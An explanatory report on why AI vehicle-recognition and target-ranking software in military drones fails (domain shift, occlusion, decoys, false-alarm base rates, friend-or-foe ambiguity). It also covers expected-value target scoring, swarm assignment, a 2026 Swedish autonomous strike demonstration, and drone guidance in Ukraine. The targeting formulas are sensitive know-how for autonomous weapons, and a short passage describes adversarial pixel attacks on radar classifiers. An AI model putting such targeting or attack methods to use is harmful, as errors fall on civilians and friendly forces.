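Domain shift is the loss of accuracy when a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Project Maven, a US military programme that began by looking for objects in drone video, had this problem on its first deployment in 2017. According to UAS Vision, a drone news site, the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. The team thought it important to refine the software during the first five days.

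A network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images, and those features may not belong to the vehicle. Shaya (2026) tested this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, was right on 96.8 per cent of other images from those scenes, but on only 22.8 per cent of images from a factory, a city and woodland.

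To find out why, Shaya blanked out parts of the images and retrained the network on what remained. When the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the network named the correct vehicle type 63.3 per cent of the time even with the vehicle blanked out. Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time, so the network must have been using the ground around the vehicle.

In new scenes, the background became misleading. When Shaya trained and tested the network on the vehicle alone, its accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent. That is still poor, so the background explains only part of the failure. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced these images, notes that surrounding clutter also alters the target's own radar features. It found no good method for dealing with changes of scene and angle.

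The same shortcut affects results on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a standard test for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on the full images and 73.3 per cent with the vehicle blanked out. An accuracy of 99 per cent on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will perform on unfamiliar ground. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did better than the first network when the vehicle was blanked out, which means it relied on the background even more.

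Viewing angle can cause domain shift too. Shaya trained networks on images taken at certain angles below the horizontal and tested them at those angles and others. Networks trained at a single angle were right at least 83 per cent of the time at that angle, but on average 57 per cent of the time at an angle 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A drone that spots a vehicle from far off and then dives at it passes through many such angles in one attack.

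Armies will probably have better images of their own vehicles than of the enemy's, and Shaya found that this kind of imbalance can make the poorly covered vehicles even harder to recognise. In one test, when the nearest training images of every vehicle type were 45 degrees away from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. When only a few types had this gap and the rest had training images from the test angle, accuracy for those few fell to 9.0 per cent, and the network labelled most of their images as types it knew from that angle. In the field, a drone could similarly label an unfamiliar enemy vehicle as a familiar friendly one.

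Engineers can try to fill the gaps in training data with simulated images, but these differ from real ones in appearance, background and sensor noise. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the resulting loss of accuracy as another instance of domain shift. Fokkinga and colleagues' detector scored only 26.6 after training on simulations alone, but adding simulations to eight real photographs per type raised the score from 62.9 to 77.8.

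### Distance

Accuracy can fall suddenly as distance grows. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a modified YOLO model on US Army infrared videos of four vehicles at distances between 1 and 2.5 kilometres. Its average precision (AP@0.5) was 99.6 out of 100 on test images from the same distances, but 37.7 at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, the model scored 62.2 on the T-72 tank and 16.3 on a pickup truck, possibly because the truck is smaller and gives off less heat.

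The vehicles' smaller size in the image can hardly explain the whole drop, because a vehicle looks only one-sixth shorter at 3 kilometres than at 2.5. Safdar and colleagues point out that the background clutter also changes. The score of 99.6 is probably too high as well, because the training and test frames seem to come from the same one-minute videos, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If so, the test at 3 kilometres measured the effect of new videos as well as distance, and the model would have done somewhat worse on new videos even at 2 kilometres.

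### Occlusion

Trees, walls, smoke and weather can hide part of a vehicle. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) imitated this by covering photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes. One model was right 81 per cent of the time on uncovered photographs. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when vertical bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60.2 points, to about 21 per cent, when thin streaks imitating rain covered the same share.

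This is probably because wide bars leave some parts intact, such as a wheel or a piece of the turret, while streaks break up every part of the vehicle. Real rain doesn't cover 80 per cent of a picture with opaque grey, so these figures are useful for comparing kinds of obstruction but not for predicting accuracy in a storm.

Larger models kept more of their accuracy when objects were partly covered. Averaged over all amounts and kinds of covering, a 90-million-parameter model kept 56 per cent of the accuracy it had on clear pictures, and a related 1.9-billion-parameter model kept 77 per cent. Both are far larger than the 2.6-million-parameter YOLO model in the search-and-rescue test, so limits on a drone's weight and power may also make it worse at recognising half-hidden vehicles by restricting the size of model it can run.

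Training on clear pictures can make a model worse at recognising targets in unclear ones. When van Woerden and colleagues trained only the final layer of another model on military vehicles, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 per cent to more than 80 per cent. But when simulated snow covered 30 per cent of the picture, its accuracy was 43.1 per cent, down from 49.1 per cent before the extra training. Training the whole network avoided this loss and raised accuracy on clear pictures to 93.3 per cent. Tests on clear pictures alone would not have revealed the first method's loss of accuracy in snow.

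### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

An enemy will also try to cause recognition errors. Camouflage makes a vehicle resemble its surroundings or breaks up its outline, and it can reduce contrast in both thermal and ordinary images. Alblas and colleagues list camouflage and smoke among the conditions that can degrade recognition, but their accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of either. A net or a layer of branches hides many small parts of a vehicle, more like the streaks in the occlusion tests than the bars, so it may impair recognition more than the area it covers suggests.

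Decoys are imitations of military equipment meant to draw attention or fire. They can fool a detector that is working as designed, because it gives high scores to anything with the visual features of a tank. A more sensitive detector may therefore be no better at rejecting them. Checking whether the object has ever moved or gives off heat like a real vehicle can help, but a better decoy may imitate some of that too.

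An attacker can also fool a particular classifier by calculating small changes to an image's pixels that push the network towards a wrong answer. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes too small for people to notice can make radar classifiers mislabel a target. This attack changes the digital image, so it requires access to the drone's data, which an enemy on the battlefield usually doesn't have. Getting the same result by changing a real vehicle is harder, because the change has to keep working as the drone's distance and angle vary.

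Engineers can make a network more resistant to altered images by including such images in its training. According to Wickramasinghe and colleagues, the network often must then be larger to stay accurate, which is a disadvantage on a small onboard computer.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that sounds accurate can be wrong most of the times it reports a target. Suppose a town contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks, and the detector finds 90 per cent of the tanks but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It would flag 18 tanks and 49 other vehicles, so about 73 per cent of its reports would be wrong.

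| | Flagged as a tank | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All vehicles | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or about 27 per cent. The error rate for other vehicles is low, but there are 49 times as many of them as tanks. In general:

share of alarms that are right = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the share of tanks the detector finds, f is the share of other vehicles it wrongly flags, and p is the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are tanks.

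If the same detector searches an area where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it gives 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. A commander can therefore raise the share of correct alarms from 27 to 95 per cent just by choosing a different search area.

Published precision figures have the same weakness. They depend on how common targets are in the test images, and researchers usually pick images that contain targets. For example, every photograph in Fokkinga and colleagues' test shows one of the 15 military types. A larger share of the same detector's alerts would be false if it were used over ordinary traffic.

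For 90 per cent of the alarms in the town to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 2 of the 980 vehicles that are not tanks, or 0.2 per cent instead of 5. Raising the confidence threshold would remove some false alarms but would also miss more tanks. An error rate of one in 500 is also hard to measure, because a reliable estimate needs thousands of test examples.

Decoys lower the share of alarms that are right. If the enemy adds 40 decoys to the town and the detector flags 90 per cent of them, it gives 36 more false alarms, and that share falls from 27 to about 17 per cent.

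### When a correct label is not enough

A detector that recognised every type of tank correctly could still select the wrong target, because Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 and other Soviet designs. If 40 per cent of the T-72s in an area belong to the drone's own side, a drone that attacks any T-72 it finds will hit a friendly one 40 per cent of the time.

Most training data contains nothing that would let software learn to tell whose vehicle is in the image. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) introduces a benchmark of drone videos from social media, chosen to resemble real combat. Its three classes are heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and trucks. Neither these classes nor those in the other studies described here indicate whose vehicle it is.

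Painted markings can show which side a vehicle belongs to, but they are small. Through a 60-degree lens, a mark half a metre high and 100 metres away spans about 3 pixels in a 640-pixel frame and about 17 in a 3,840-pixel frame. Mud can cover it, a thermal camera may not show it, and the enemy can copy it. An army therefore needs information from outside the picture, such as the positions of its own units or a record of where the vehicle came from.

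A vehicle can also change hands and still look the same. If a crew captures an enemy tank and drives it back towards its own lines, a rule such as "any T-72 coming from the east is hostile" would lead a drone to attack its own side.

A classifier can correctly label an enemy tank as "tank" with a score of 0.99, but the tank may still not be a valid target. Its crew may be surrendering, or civilians may be close by. The crew may also have abandoned the tank, in which case an attack could waste the drone's only warhead, although an army may still want to destroy a tank that the enemy could recover.

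Software could in principle learn some signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white flag. But people appear smaller than vehicles in images, and recognizing a surrender can require a few seconds of movement, which a single frame does not show. Shuvo and colleagues' data has a class for soldiers but no separate class for those who are wounded or surrendering.

### How often people get it wrong

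Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human operators also make mistakes. People attacked the wrong vehicles long before software was involved, and drone operators often have to judge a few blurred pixels in a hurry. Unlike software, people also get tired. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes sorting and labelling imagery as tedious work that can lead to burnout and mistakes from fatigue.

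Measured comparisons are rare. A week after Maven's first combat trials began, its software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited by Trajectory Magazine. In later US tests, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were 84 per cent accurate, according to published accounts. The two Maven figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the software got worse. Both predate the newest models and concern software that supports analysts, not software on a small drone.

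Software may since have caught up with people on clear photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues wondered whether their best detectors were levelling off because they had reached human performance, but did not test people on the same images. The 84 per cent figure is still a useful warning that human approval leaves many errors in place.

The town example shows how much human approval might help. If an analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time, for tanks and other vehicles alike, checked all 67 alarms, she would approve about 15 of the 18 tanks and about 8 of the 49 other vehicles. Roughly two-thirds of the approved targets would be tanks, compared with 27 per cent of the original alarms, but a third of the attacks would still hit other vehicles.

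This calculation optimistically assumes that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A truck that the software mistakes for a tank may look like one to her too, especially if she sees the same blurred image already labelled "tank". She also can't tell from that image alone whether a tank is friendly. She is more likely to catch these errors if she has a map of friendly positions, a second camera or a radio link to troops nearby.

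Software errors can also spread further than human ones. An exhausted operator may misjudge the few vehicles in front of him, but a thousand drones running the same model may all misjudge the same type of truck. Once somebody had noticed the fault, an army could correct it in every drone with one update.

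## How targets are ranked

An army rarely has enough weapons to attack everything it finds, so it has to rank its targets. Staff officers did this with written lists long before drones carried computers. The software on a drone applies a similar list, but it needs numbers where the officers could rely on judgement.

### Target lists without AI

US Army doctrine distinguishes between high-value and high-payoff targets. A high-value target is something the enemy commander needs to carry out his plan. A high-payoff target is one whose loss would significantly help the army's own plan succeed. An enemy about to cross a river needs its bridging vehicles, so they are high-value targets. If the brigade on the far bank plans to stop the crossing, the vehicles are high-payoff targets too. If the brigade plans to withdraw before the enemy arrives, it may prefer to use its weapons against the artillery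 that could shell its columns on the road.

Intelligence officers propose the high-value targets. The staff then tests its own plan against the enemy's likely moves to see which enemy losses would help most, and draws up a high-payoff target list in order of priority. The order can change from one phase of an operation to the next. The commander approves the list, even where software at headquarters has suggested some entries. Companion documents set out how to attack each kind of target and how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. Hospitals and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list, whatever their military value.

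For the brigade hunting radars, the list might put air-defence radars first, tanks second and supply trucks third. It doesn't show how much more valuable a radar is than a tank, and officers rarely need to know. A gunner with a poor view of a possible radar and a clear view of a tank can work out what the commander would want.

American special forces have long scored possible targets without AI, using a method called CARVER. Planners rate such things as how critical a target is, how easy it is to reach and how quickly the enemy could repair it, then add up the ratings and compare the totals. A drone can do similar arithmetic many times a minute, using its own detections as inputs.

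### From a fixed order to a score

The simplest automated ranking is a fixed order of classes. The drone attacks a radar if it has detected one, otherwise a tank, otherwise a truck. An officer can read this rule and predict what the drone will do. But the rule doesn't account for the detector's confidence, so a doubtful radar always outranks an obvious tank. Engineers can require a minimum confidence, such as 0.5, but then the drone disregards a possible radar scored 0.49 and ranks one scored 0.51 above every tank in view.

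A score can combine value and confidence. Suppose the brigade values a radar vehicle at 10, a tank at 7 and a supply truck at 2. The drone has found one possible example of each, called A, B and C. If the confidence scores are true probabilities and hitting the wrong thing has a value of zero, the expected value of an attack is the target's value times the confidence.

| Target | Value | Confidence | Expected value | If a mistake costs 5 | If a mistake costs 30 |
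|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, radar vehicle | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| B, tank | 7 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| C, supply truck | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.65 | 0.4 |

A fixed order would choose A, but ranking by expected value puts B first. If the drone flies closer and gets a better view of A, B stays ahead until the confidence in A passes 0.56, because at that point A's expected value (10 × 0.56 = 5.6) equals B's.

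The fourth column leaves out the chance that the attack fails. If A stands in the open, where an attack succeeds nine times in ten, its expected value becomes 4.0 × 0.9 = 3.6. If B is under trees, where an attack succeeds half the time, its expected value falls to 2.8, and A ranks first.

The formula also sets the penalty for attacking the wrong object at zero, as if the attack were only wasted, though that object could be a school bus. The last two columns subtract a penalty for mistakes, multiplied by the chance of making one, and assume that every attack hits what it is aimed at. With a penalty of 5, confidence in A would have to exceed 0.64 for A to rank above B, compared with 0.56 without a penalty. With a penalty of 30, only the truck is worth attacking.

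The ranking depends on how a formula combines these factors as well as on the numbers. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes the company's system for drones, which uses a weighted scoring formula to rank all current detections by criteria the user can set for each mission. Some weighted formulas add their terms instead of multiplying them, which lets a high value make up for very low confidence about what the object is. Suppose a formula gives value 70 per cent of the weight and confidence 30 per cent. With value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 and B scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.73. Here A ranks higher, and confidence in it would have to fall to 0.1 before B drew level.

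According to Scaleout, its software updates the ranking as new detections arrive and old ones age, and a more important target that comes into view can displace the current one without an operator doing anything. If A and B have nearly equal scores and the confidence in A wavers between 0.55 and 0.57, they will keep swapping first place. A drone that always pursued the top-ranked target would then keep changing course, so a designer has to decide how much higher a new target must score before the drone switches.

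The ranking also covers only targets the drone has already detected, so being ranked first is not in itself a reason to attack a target. Suppose the drone has found only the truck, with an expected value of 1.9, and can stay in the air for another 20 minutes. If it has a 40 per cent chance of finding a tank as clear as B in that time, waiting is worth at least 0.4 × 5.6 = 2.24, even if the truck has gone by then. This is more than the expected value of attacking the truck now.

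### What a wrong confidence score does

Suppose the detector reports 0.6 for A, although such detections are right only 40 per cent of the time. A's expected value appears to be 6.0, so the drone chooses it over B. The true expected value is 4.0, so the brigade loses 1.6 points, more than a quarter of B's expected value. The drone will also hit something other than a radar in six out of ten such attacks.

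If the detector's scores were all too high by the same proportion, the ranking would not change. For example, if the true probabilities were a fifth lower than the reported ones, the expected values would be 3.2, 4.5 and 1.5, and B would still rank first. But the decision whether to attack could be wrong. With a penalty of 5, attacking A would do slightly more harm than good, though the reported scores would make it look worthwhile.

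Errors are rarely that uniform. A detector may be well calibrated for tanks, which were common in its training data, and badly calibrated for a rare type of radar. Its scores can also become inaccurate when the surroundings change. Suppose engineers calibrated it on pictures in which half the vehicles were tanks, so that a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the object is a tank. The drone then flies over the town described earlier, where there are 49 other vehicles for every tank. The same score now means odds of 4 to 49, or a 7.5 per cent chance that the object is a tank. B's true expected value falls from 5.6 to about 0.5.

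A's score would also fall, because radars are rare in towns. Trucks are common there, so C would keep most of its score and rank first. Better calibration would therefore correct one error but expose another, because a truck in a town is probably civilian.

Choosing the highest score also tends to pick out mistakes. If a drone passes over 100 ordinary trucks, a ladder on the roof of one might make the detector report "radar vehicle, 0.6". That truck would score 6.0 and go to the top of the list, above a real tank at 5.6. Even if the detector is right about the other 99, the drone attacks only the top-ranked object. The more objects a drone examines, the more likely it is that an exaggerated score will rank first.

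### Dividing several drones among several targets

With several drones, the best target for one depends on where the others are going. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. The standard version minimises the expected value of the targets left standing:

expected value left = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that drone i destroys it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Each drone gets one target. The product Π is the chance that a target survives every drone sent against it, and the sum Σ adds up the surviving value over all targets.

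Suppose two drones can each destroy either the radar or the tank with probability 0.6, and that the targets' identities are certain.

| Plan | Expected value destroyed | Expected value left |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack the radar | 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Both attack the tank | 7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 5.9 | 11.1 |
| One attacks each | 6.0 + 4.2 = 10.2 | 6.8 |

If each drone ranked the targets by itself, both would choose the radar. But a second attack on the radar helps only if the first fails, so it adds an average of 2.4 points, compared with 4.2 for attacking the tank. Splitting the drones between the two targets is therefore better here. If the second target were the supply truck, worth 2, splitting them would destroy an average of 7.2 points, while sending both to the radar would destroy 8.4. With these probabilities, sending both to the radar is better whenever the second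 target is worth less than 4.

The formula assumes that the two drones fail independently. But two drones with the same software may both lose track of a radar against the same snowy background. If the second always fails when the first does, sending both to the radar destroys only 6.0 points.

Two drones and two targets allow four plans, but 20 drones and 20 targets allow about 10²⁶. In 1986, Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method finds the best plan in every case without the computing time growing explosively as the numbers rise, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

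The problem is easy when the drones are interchangeable. Software can assign them one at a time, sending each where it adds the most expected value, and the result is the best possible plan. When the drones differ, this method can miss the best plan. Suppose drone 1 has a 0.6 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.5 chance of destroying the tank, while drone 2 has a 0.5 chance against the radar and can't reach the tank. The method sends drone 1 to the radar for an expected 6.0 points, then sends drone 2 there for another 2.0. Sending drone 1 to the tank and drone 2 to the radar would give an expected 8.5 points instead of 8.0.

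The shortcut always achieves at least half the value of the best plan, and usually much more, so the difficulty of computing the best plan is a weak reason to expect people to keep dividing up targets by hand. Errors in the values and probabilities will probably reduce a swarm's effectiveness more than an imperfect plan will.

Manufacturers already advertise such coordination. FlightGlobal describes a concept from the European missile maker MBDA in which an aircraft releases four missiles against an air-defence radar, two missile launchers and an aircraft shelter. If one missile stops communicating, the others treat it as lost and redistribute the targets so that one of them still attacks the most important target. This prioritises the top-ranked target but doesn't necessarily maximise the total value destroyed. The silent missile may also be jammed but still flying, in which case two missiles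 could hit the radar while a launcher survives.

*Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* (McNabb, 2025) describes a demonstration video for Nemyx, software from the German-American company Auterion, in which a swarm attacks two tanks at once with several drones on each. This is evidence that the drones coordinate, but little evidence that they rank targets, because the two tanks are similar.

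BAE Systems' *What are swarm munitions* describes swarm munitions as attacking targets "chosen by human controllers". On that definition, people decide which vehicles to destroy, and software assigns the munitions to them. A drone in one of BAE's own programmes has gone further than this.

### The Swedish demonstration of January 2026

BAE Systems Bofors, the group's Swedish weapons maker, leads the programme, which is called ALMA, for Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition. It aims to produce a cheap loitering munition built from interchangeable parts. According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, the company first showed the concept publicly in January 2026 at Winter Demo 2026 in Sweden. Scaleout, founded by Uppsala University researchers in 2018, supplied the targeting software.

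Before the flight, people set the mission's parameters, including which kind of target mattered most. According to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. Someone then pressed a button to start the system.

The drone searched for about 200 seconds. Its onboard computer detected possible targets, worked out their positions and ranked first an armoured engineering vehicle, a type used to clear mines and obstacles or dig defences. The drone then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick* reports that the whole mission took less than 320 seconds, which leaves about two minutes between the end of the search and the attack.

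A pilot stood by as a failsafe and could have taken control, but the drone finished the task by itself. The human was therefore on the loop, and under the US definition a weapon used this way would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The software found an object that matched a preference people had already expressed, and did not work out for itself that engineering vehicles were important. TecnoAndroid describes the vehicle as the highest-value target that the mission provided for.

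Tom's Hardware reports that the drone completed the mission without needing communication, while Amir reports a continuous connection throughout. Both can be true, because a drone can have a working data link that its targeting software doesn't use. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company's own summary of the ALMA demonstration, claims autonomy "without reliance on external processing or continuous radio links". That leaves open whether the link was on, but it probably was, since a standby pilot needs some connection to take over. The flight is therefore good evidence that the software can run entirely on board, but weaker evidence of how the drone would behave under jamming. Scaleout helped test a deliberately severed connection in June 2026, but that test used computers on the ground and involved no attack.

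It is also unclear whether the published accounts describe one flight or two. In February 2026, Scaleout described a strike demonstration at a test site in Karlskoga, in which a drone searched, ranked targets and pursued one in fog at −18°C. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test from the ALMA flight, but Amir places Winter Demo 2026 in Karlskoga too, where BAE Systems Bofors has its headquarters.

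The companies' pages don't make clear whether Scaleout's February account describes the January strike. The account never mentions ALMA, and its target types are a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but not an engineering vehicle. But both the account and Scaleout's summary of the ALMA demonstration mention Arctic conditions. Most likely, there was a single series of tests with more than one flight or set of targets, but this is an inference. Until one of the companies clarifies this, the technical results from February shouldn't be treated as measurements of the January strike.

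Scaleout reports that the drone kept pursuing its target when the detector briefly lost it, and that combining many sightings brought the estimated position to within one or two metres of the true one. No operator was in the loop during the pursuit. These results are impressive if they hold up, but the company is describing its own product and does not say how often the software ranked the wrong object first. The test also can't show how often that would happen on a battlefield, because it took place on a range where the organisers decided which vehicles were present.

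The strike was also less official than some headlines imply. Amir notes that BAE's press release doesn't mention it. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, gave Scaleout €100,000 for a separate reconnaissance project, and Tom's Hardware points out that no NATO order or combat use has followed.

### Who sets the values

The drone in Sweden took its preferences from people, so its choice of target depends on who sets them. A commander who approves a high-payoff target list approves an order, and many sets of numbers fit the same order. For example, values of 10, 7 and 2 for radars, tanks and trucks give the same order as 10, 4 and 2. But with the second set, the tank's expected value falls from 5.6 to 3.2, below the doubtful radar's 4.0, so the drone attacks the radar instead. Whoever turns the list into numbers can therefore change the target while keeping to the order the commander approved.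 That person could be a junior staff officer, or an engineer at the manufacturer who chose the default settings.

The penalty for mistakes is even harder to set, because an ordinary target list doesn't include one. Someone has to decide how many destroyed radars would justify destroying one bus by mistake, or leave the penalty out of the formula, which sets it to zero. Many officers would refuse to choose a number. They might prefer a strict rule, such as a ban on attacks below a certain confidence level, to a penalty that a sufficiently valuable target can outweigh.

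Writing the values down lets others inspect them. Before a mission, a lawyer or senior officer can read the table of numbers and test what the drone would do in many invented situations, which they couldn't do with a pilot's instincts. But this works only if reviewers see the actual values for the mission, so a system that lets users change its criteria for each mission needs a new check every time.

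### How values go stale

A target's position goes out of date faster than other information about it. When the drone loses sight of its target, Scaleout's software flies the drone to the target's last known position while the camera keeps searching. The software also stores the time and confidence of the last sighting, to help judge whether the pursuit is still worthwhile. After one minute, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres of where it was last seen, an area of more than a square kilometre. If the drone then finds a vehicle of the right type, that vehicle may not be the original target.

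The values in the drone's table can also go out of date, and no camera can detect this. Suppose the brigade gives engineering vehicles the top value, 10, because the enemy is about to attack through a minefield. Destroying such a vehicle while it is clearing a lane through the mines could stop the whole assault. An hour later the assault has failed, and the same vehicle is towing wrecks off a road. Because it looks the same, the detector assigns it the same class with the same confidence, and the drone still values it at 10, although destroying it would now gain the brigade almost nothing.

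The military advantage of destroying a target also depends on what else the army destroys, but the assignment formula adds up the values of targets as though they were independent. If two radars cover the same valley, destroying one may achieve nothing while the other still works, but destroying both may open the valley to aircraft. Planners can include these dependencies in a more complicated formula, but only for the combinations they have thought of.

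The law reflects this dependence on circumstances. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective partly by the advantage that attacking it offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Proportionality requires judging whether the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to that advantage. A value assigned by vehicle type before launch is at best a prediction of that advantage.

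Priority lists for human gunners also go out of date. A list may be six hours old, and staffs under pressure don't always revise it. But a gunner may hear on the radio that the assault has collapsed, or see that the vehicle is towing wrecks, and ask whether the order still stands. A drone can receive a new table of values in flight only if its link works.

How much this matters depends on the length of the mission. In the Swedish demonstration, the strike came at most a little over five minutes after the start, so the values had little time to go out of date. They are more likely to do so on a loitering munition that waits for hours behind enemy lines. Jamming, the main reason for putting the ranking on board, can also stop corrections from reaching the munition. Designers could make the values expire, so that a drone that had received no update for 30 minutes would no longer attack. But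 an enemy who knew of the limit could keep jamming until the values expired.

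## What drones decide for themselves in the war in Ukraine

The companies in the Swedish demonstration could describe what their software had done, but in a war, outsiders have to work this out from wreckage, videos, soldiers' accounts and manufacturers' claims. The word "autonomous" is little help because Ukraine has no official definition of it and its armed forces use it for almost any unmanned machine, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A drone that soldiers call autonomous may only hold its course, or it may choose whom to attack.

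### Steering to a target that a person chose

The best-documented kind of autonomy in the war is terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through the last part of its flight. Russia and Ukraine have been concentrating on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes one strike that used terminal guidance in Salon. In November 2025, a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies while watching its video through goggles, lost its link to the operator and then hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had chosen the tank, and software guided the drone to it.

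The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) gives a fuller account of a similar attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses, and jamming had defeated two attacks by ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They compared the camera picture with a digital map, agreed on which building to hit and flipped a switch to start the attack. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall.

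Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, lets other manufacturers' drones steer themselves towards a target the pilot has chosen. The pilot flies towards the target, places a cursor over it and approves the attack. The software then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it. A New York Times reporter watched a test in which an unarmed drone kept catching up with a car for half an hour, whatever the driver did. The conditions were easy, with daylight, a single vehicle and no trees or power lines in the way.

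Simple trackers follow a pattern of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. Newer software from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, recognises the vehicle itself and can follow it through shadows and past trees, according to the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

Early Underdog modules could steer a drone for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the modules could steer for the last 2,000. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers these distances in 20 and 100 seconds, so a pilot who uses the full range makes the last decision 100 seconds before impact, and may make it with a much worse view. Through the 60-degree lens described earlier, a tank 2,000 metres away is about 4 pixels high even in a frame 3,840 pixels wide, which is half of what Johnson's criteria require for an even chance of recognising it. The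 pilot would need a zoom lens, or a report from another drone that the object is a tank.

Russia has fitted similar guidance to some of its Gerans, long-range attack drones derived from the Iranian Shahed-136. Most fly a route that people programmed before launch. McAuliffe writes that some also carry a seeker, which lets the onboard computer guide the final phase of flight after an operator has selected the target.

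Ukrainian sources disagree about whether any Shahed drones select targets themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, who says the MS001 version "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". But analysts cited by UNITED24 Media describe the vision system on a new Shahed as the equivalent of a missile's seeker. Both accounts mention the same type of Nvidia computer, which could run either kind of software, so its presence doesn't show which account is right.

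According to tportal, Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said on social media in June 2026 that cameras able to find a target and keep it in focus were no longer unusual. He said software that picks the target and decides to attack was still in the early stages of combat testing on both sides.

A video of a strike can also make a drone look more independent than it was. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said in an interview that he could switch on an aid that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The Lancet's manufacturer has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. However, Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such attack thought the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

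### How much guidance improves the hit rate

According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, drone attacks succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent of the time with it. The study draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, so these figures probably come from the interviews rather than from a trial. Azhnyuk gives almost the same figures, which he calls preliminary, for one brigade that used his company's products. Litnarovych reports a release in which The Fourth Law also claims that its module makes missions two to five times as successful.

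| Source of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Azhnyuk | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
| The Fourth Law's release | Not given | 2 to 5 times as high | The company's own claim |

None of these is an independent measurement, and the companies have a financial interest in the modules. A fair comparison would have the same crews attack similar targets using drones with and without the module.

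The meaning of Azhnyuk's 80 per cent also depends on which flights it includes. The Fourth Law's module takes over for the last 500 metres, so it cannot help a drone that crashes or is shot down earlier. If the figure covers all the drones launched, at least 80 per cent of them reached that point. If as many had got that far without the module, the pilots would have missed with at least three in four of those drones. This is possible near a strong jammer, but it wouldn't be true everywhere.

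CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at a specific point on it. A near miss may be enough against a group of soldiers in the open but could leave a tank undamaged.

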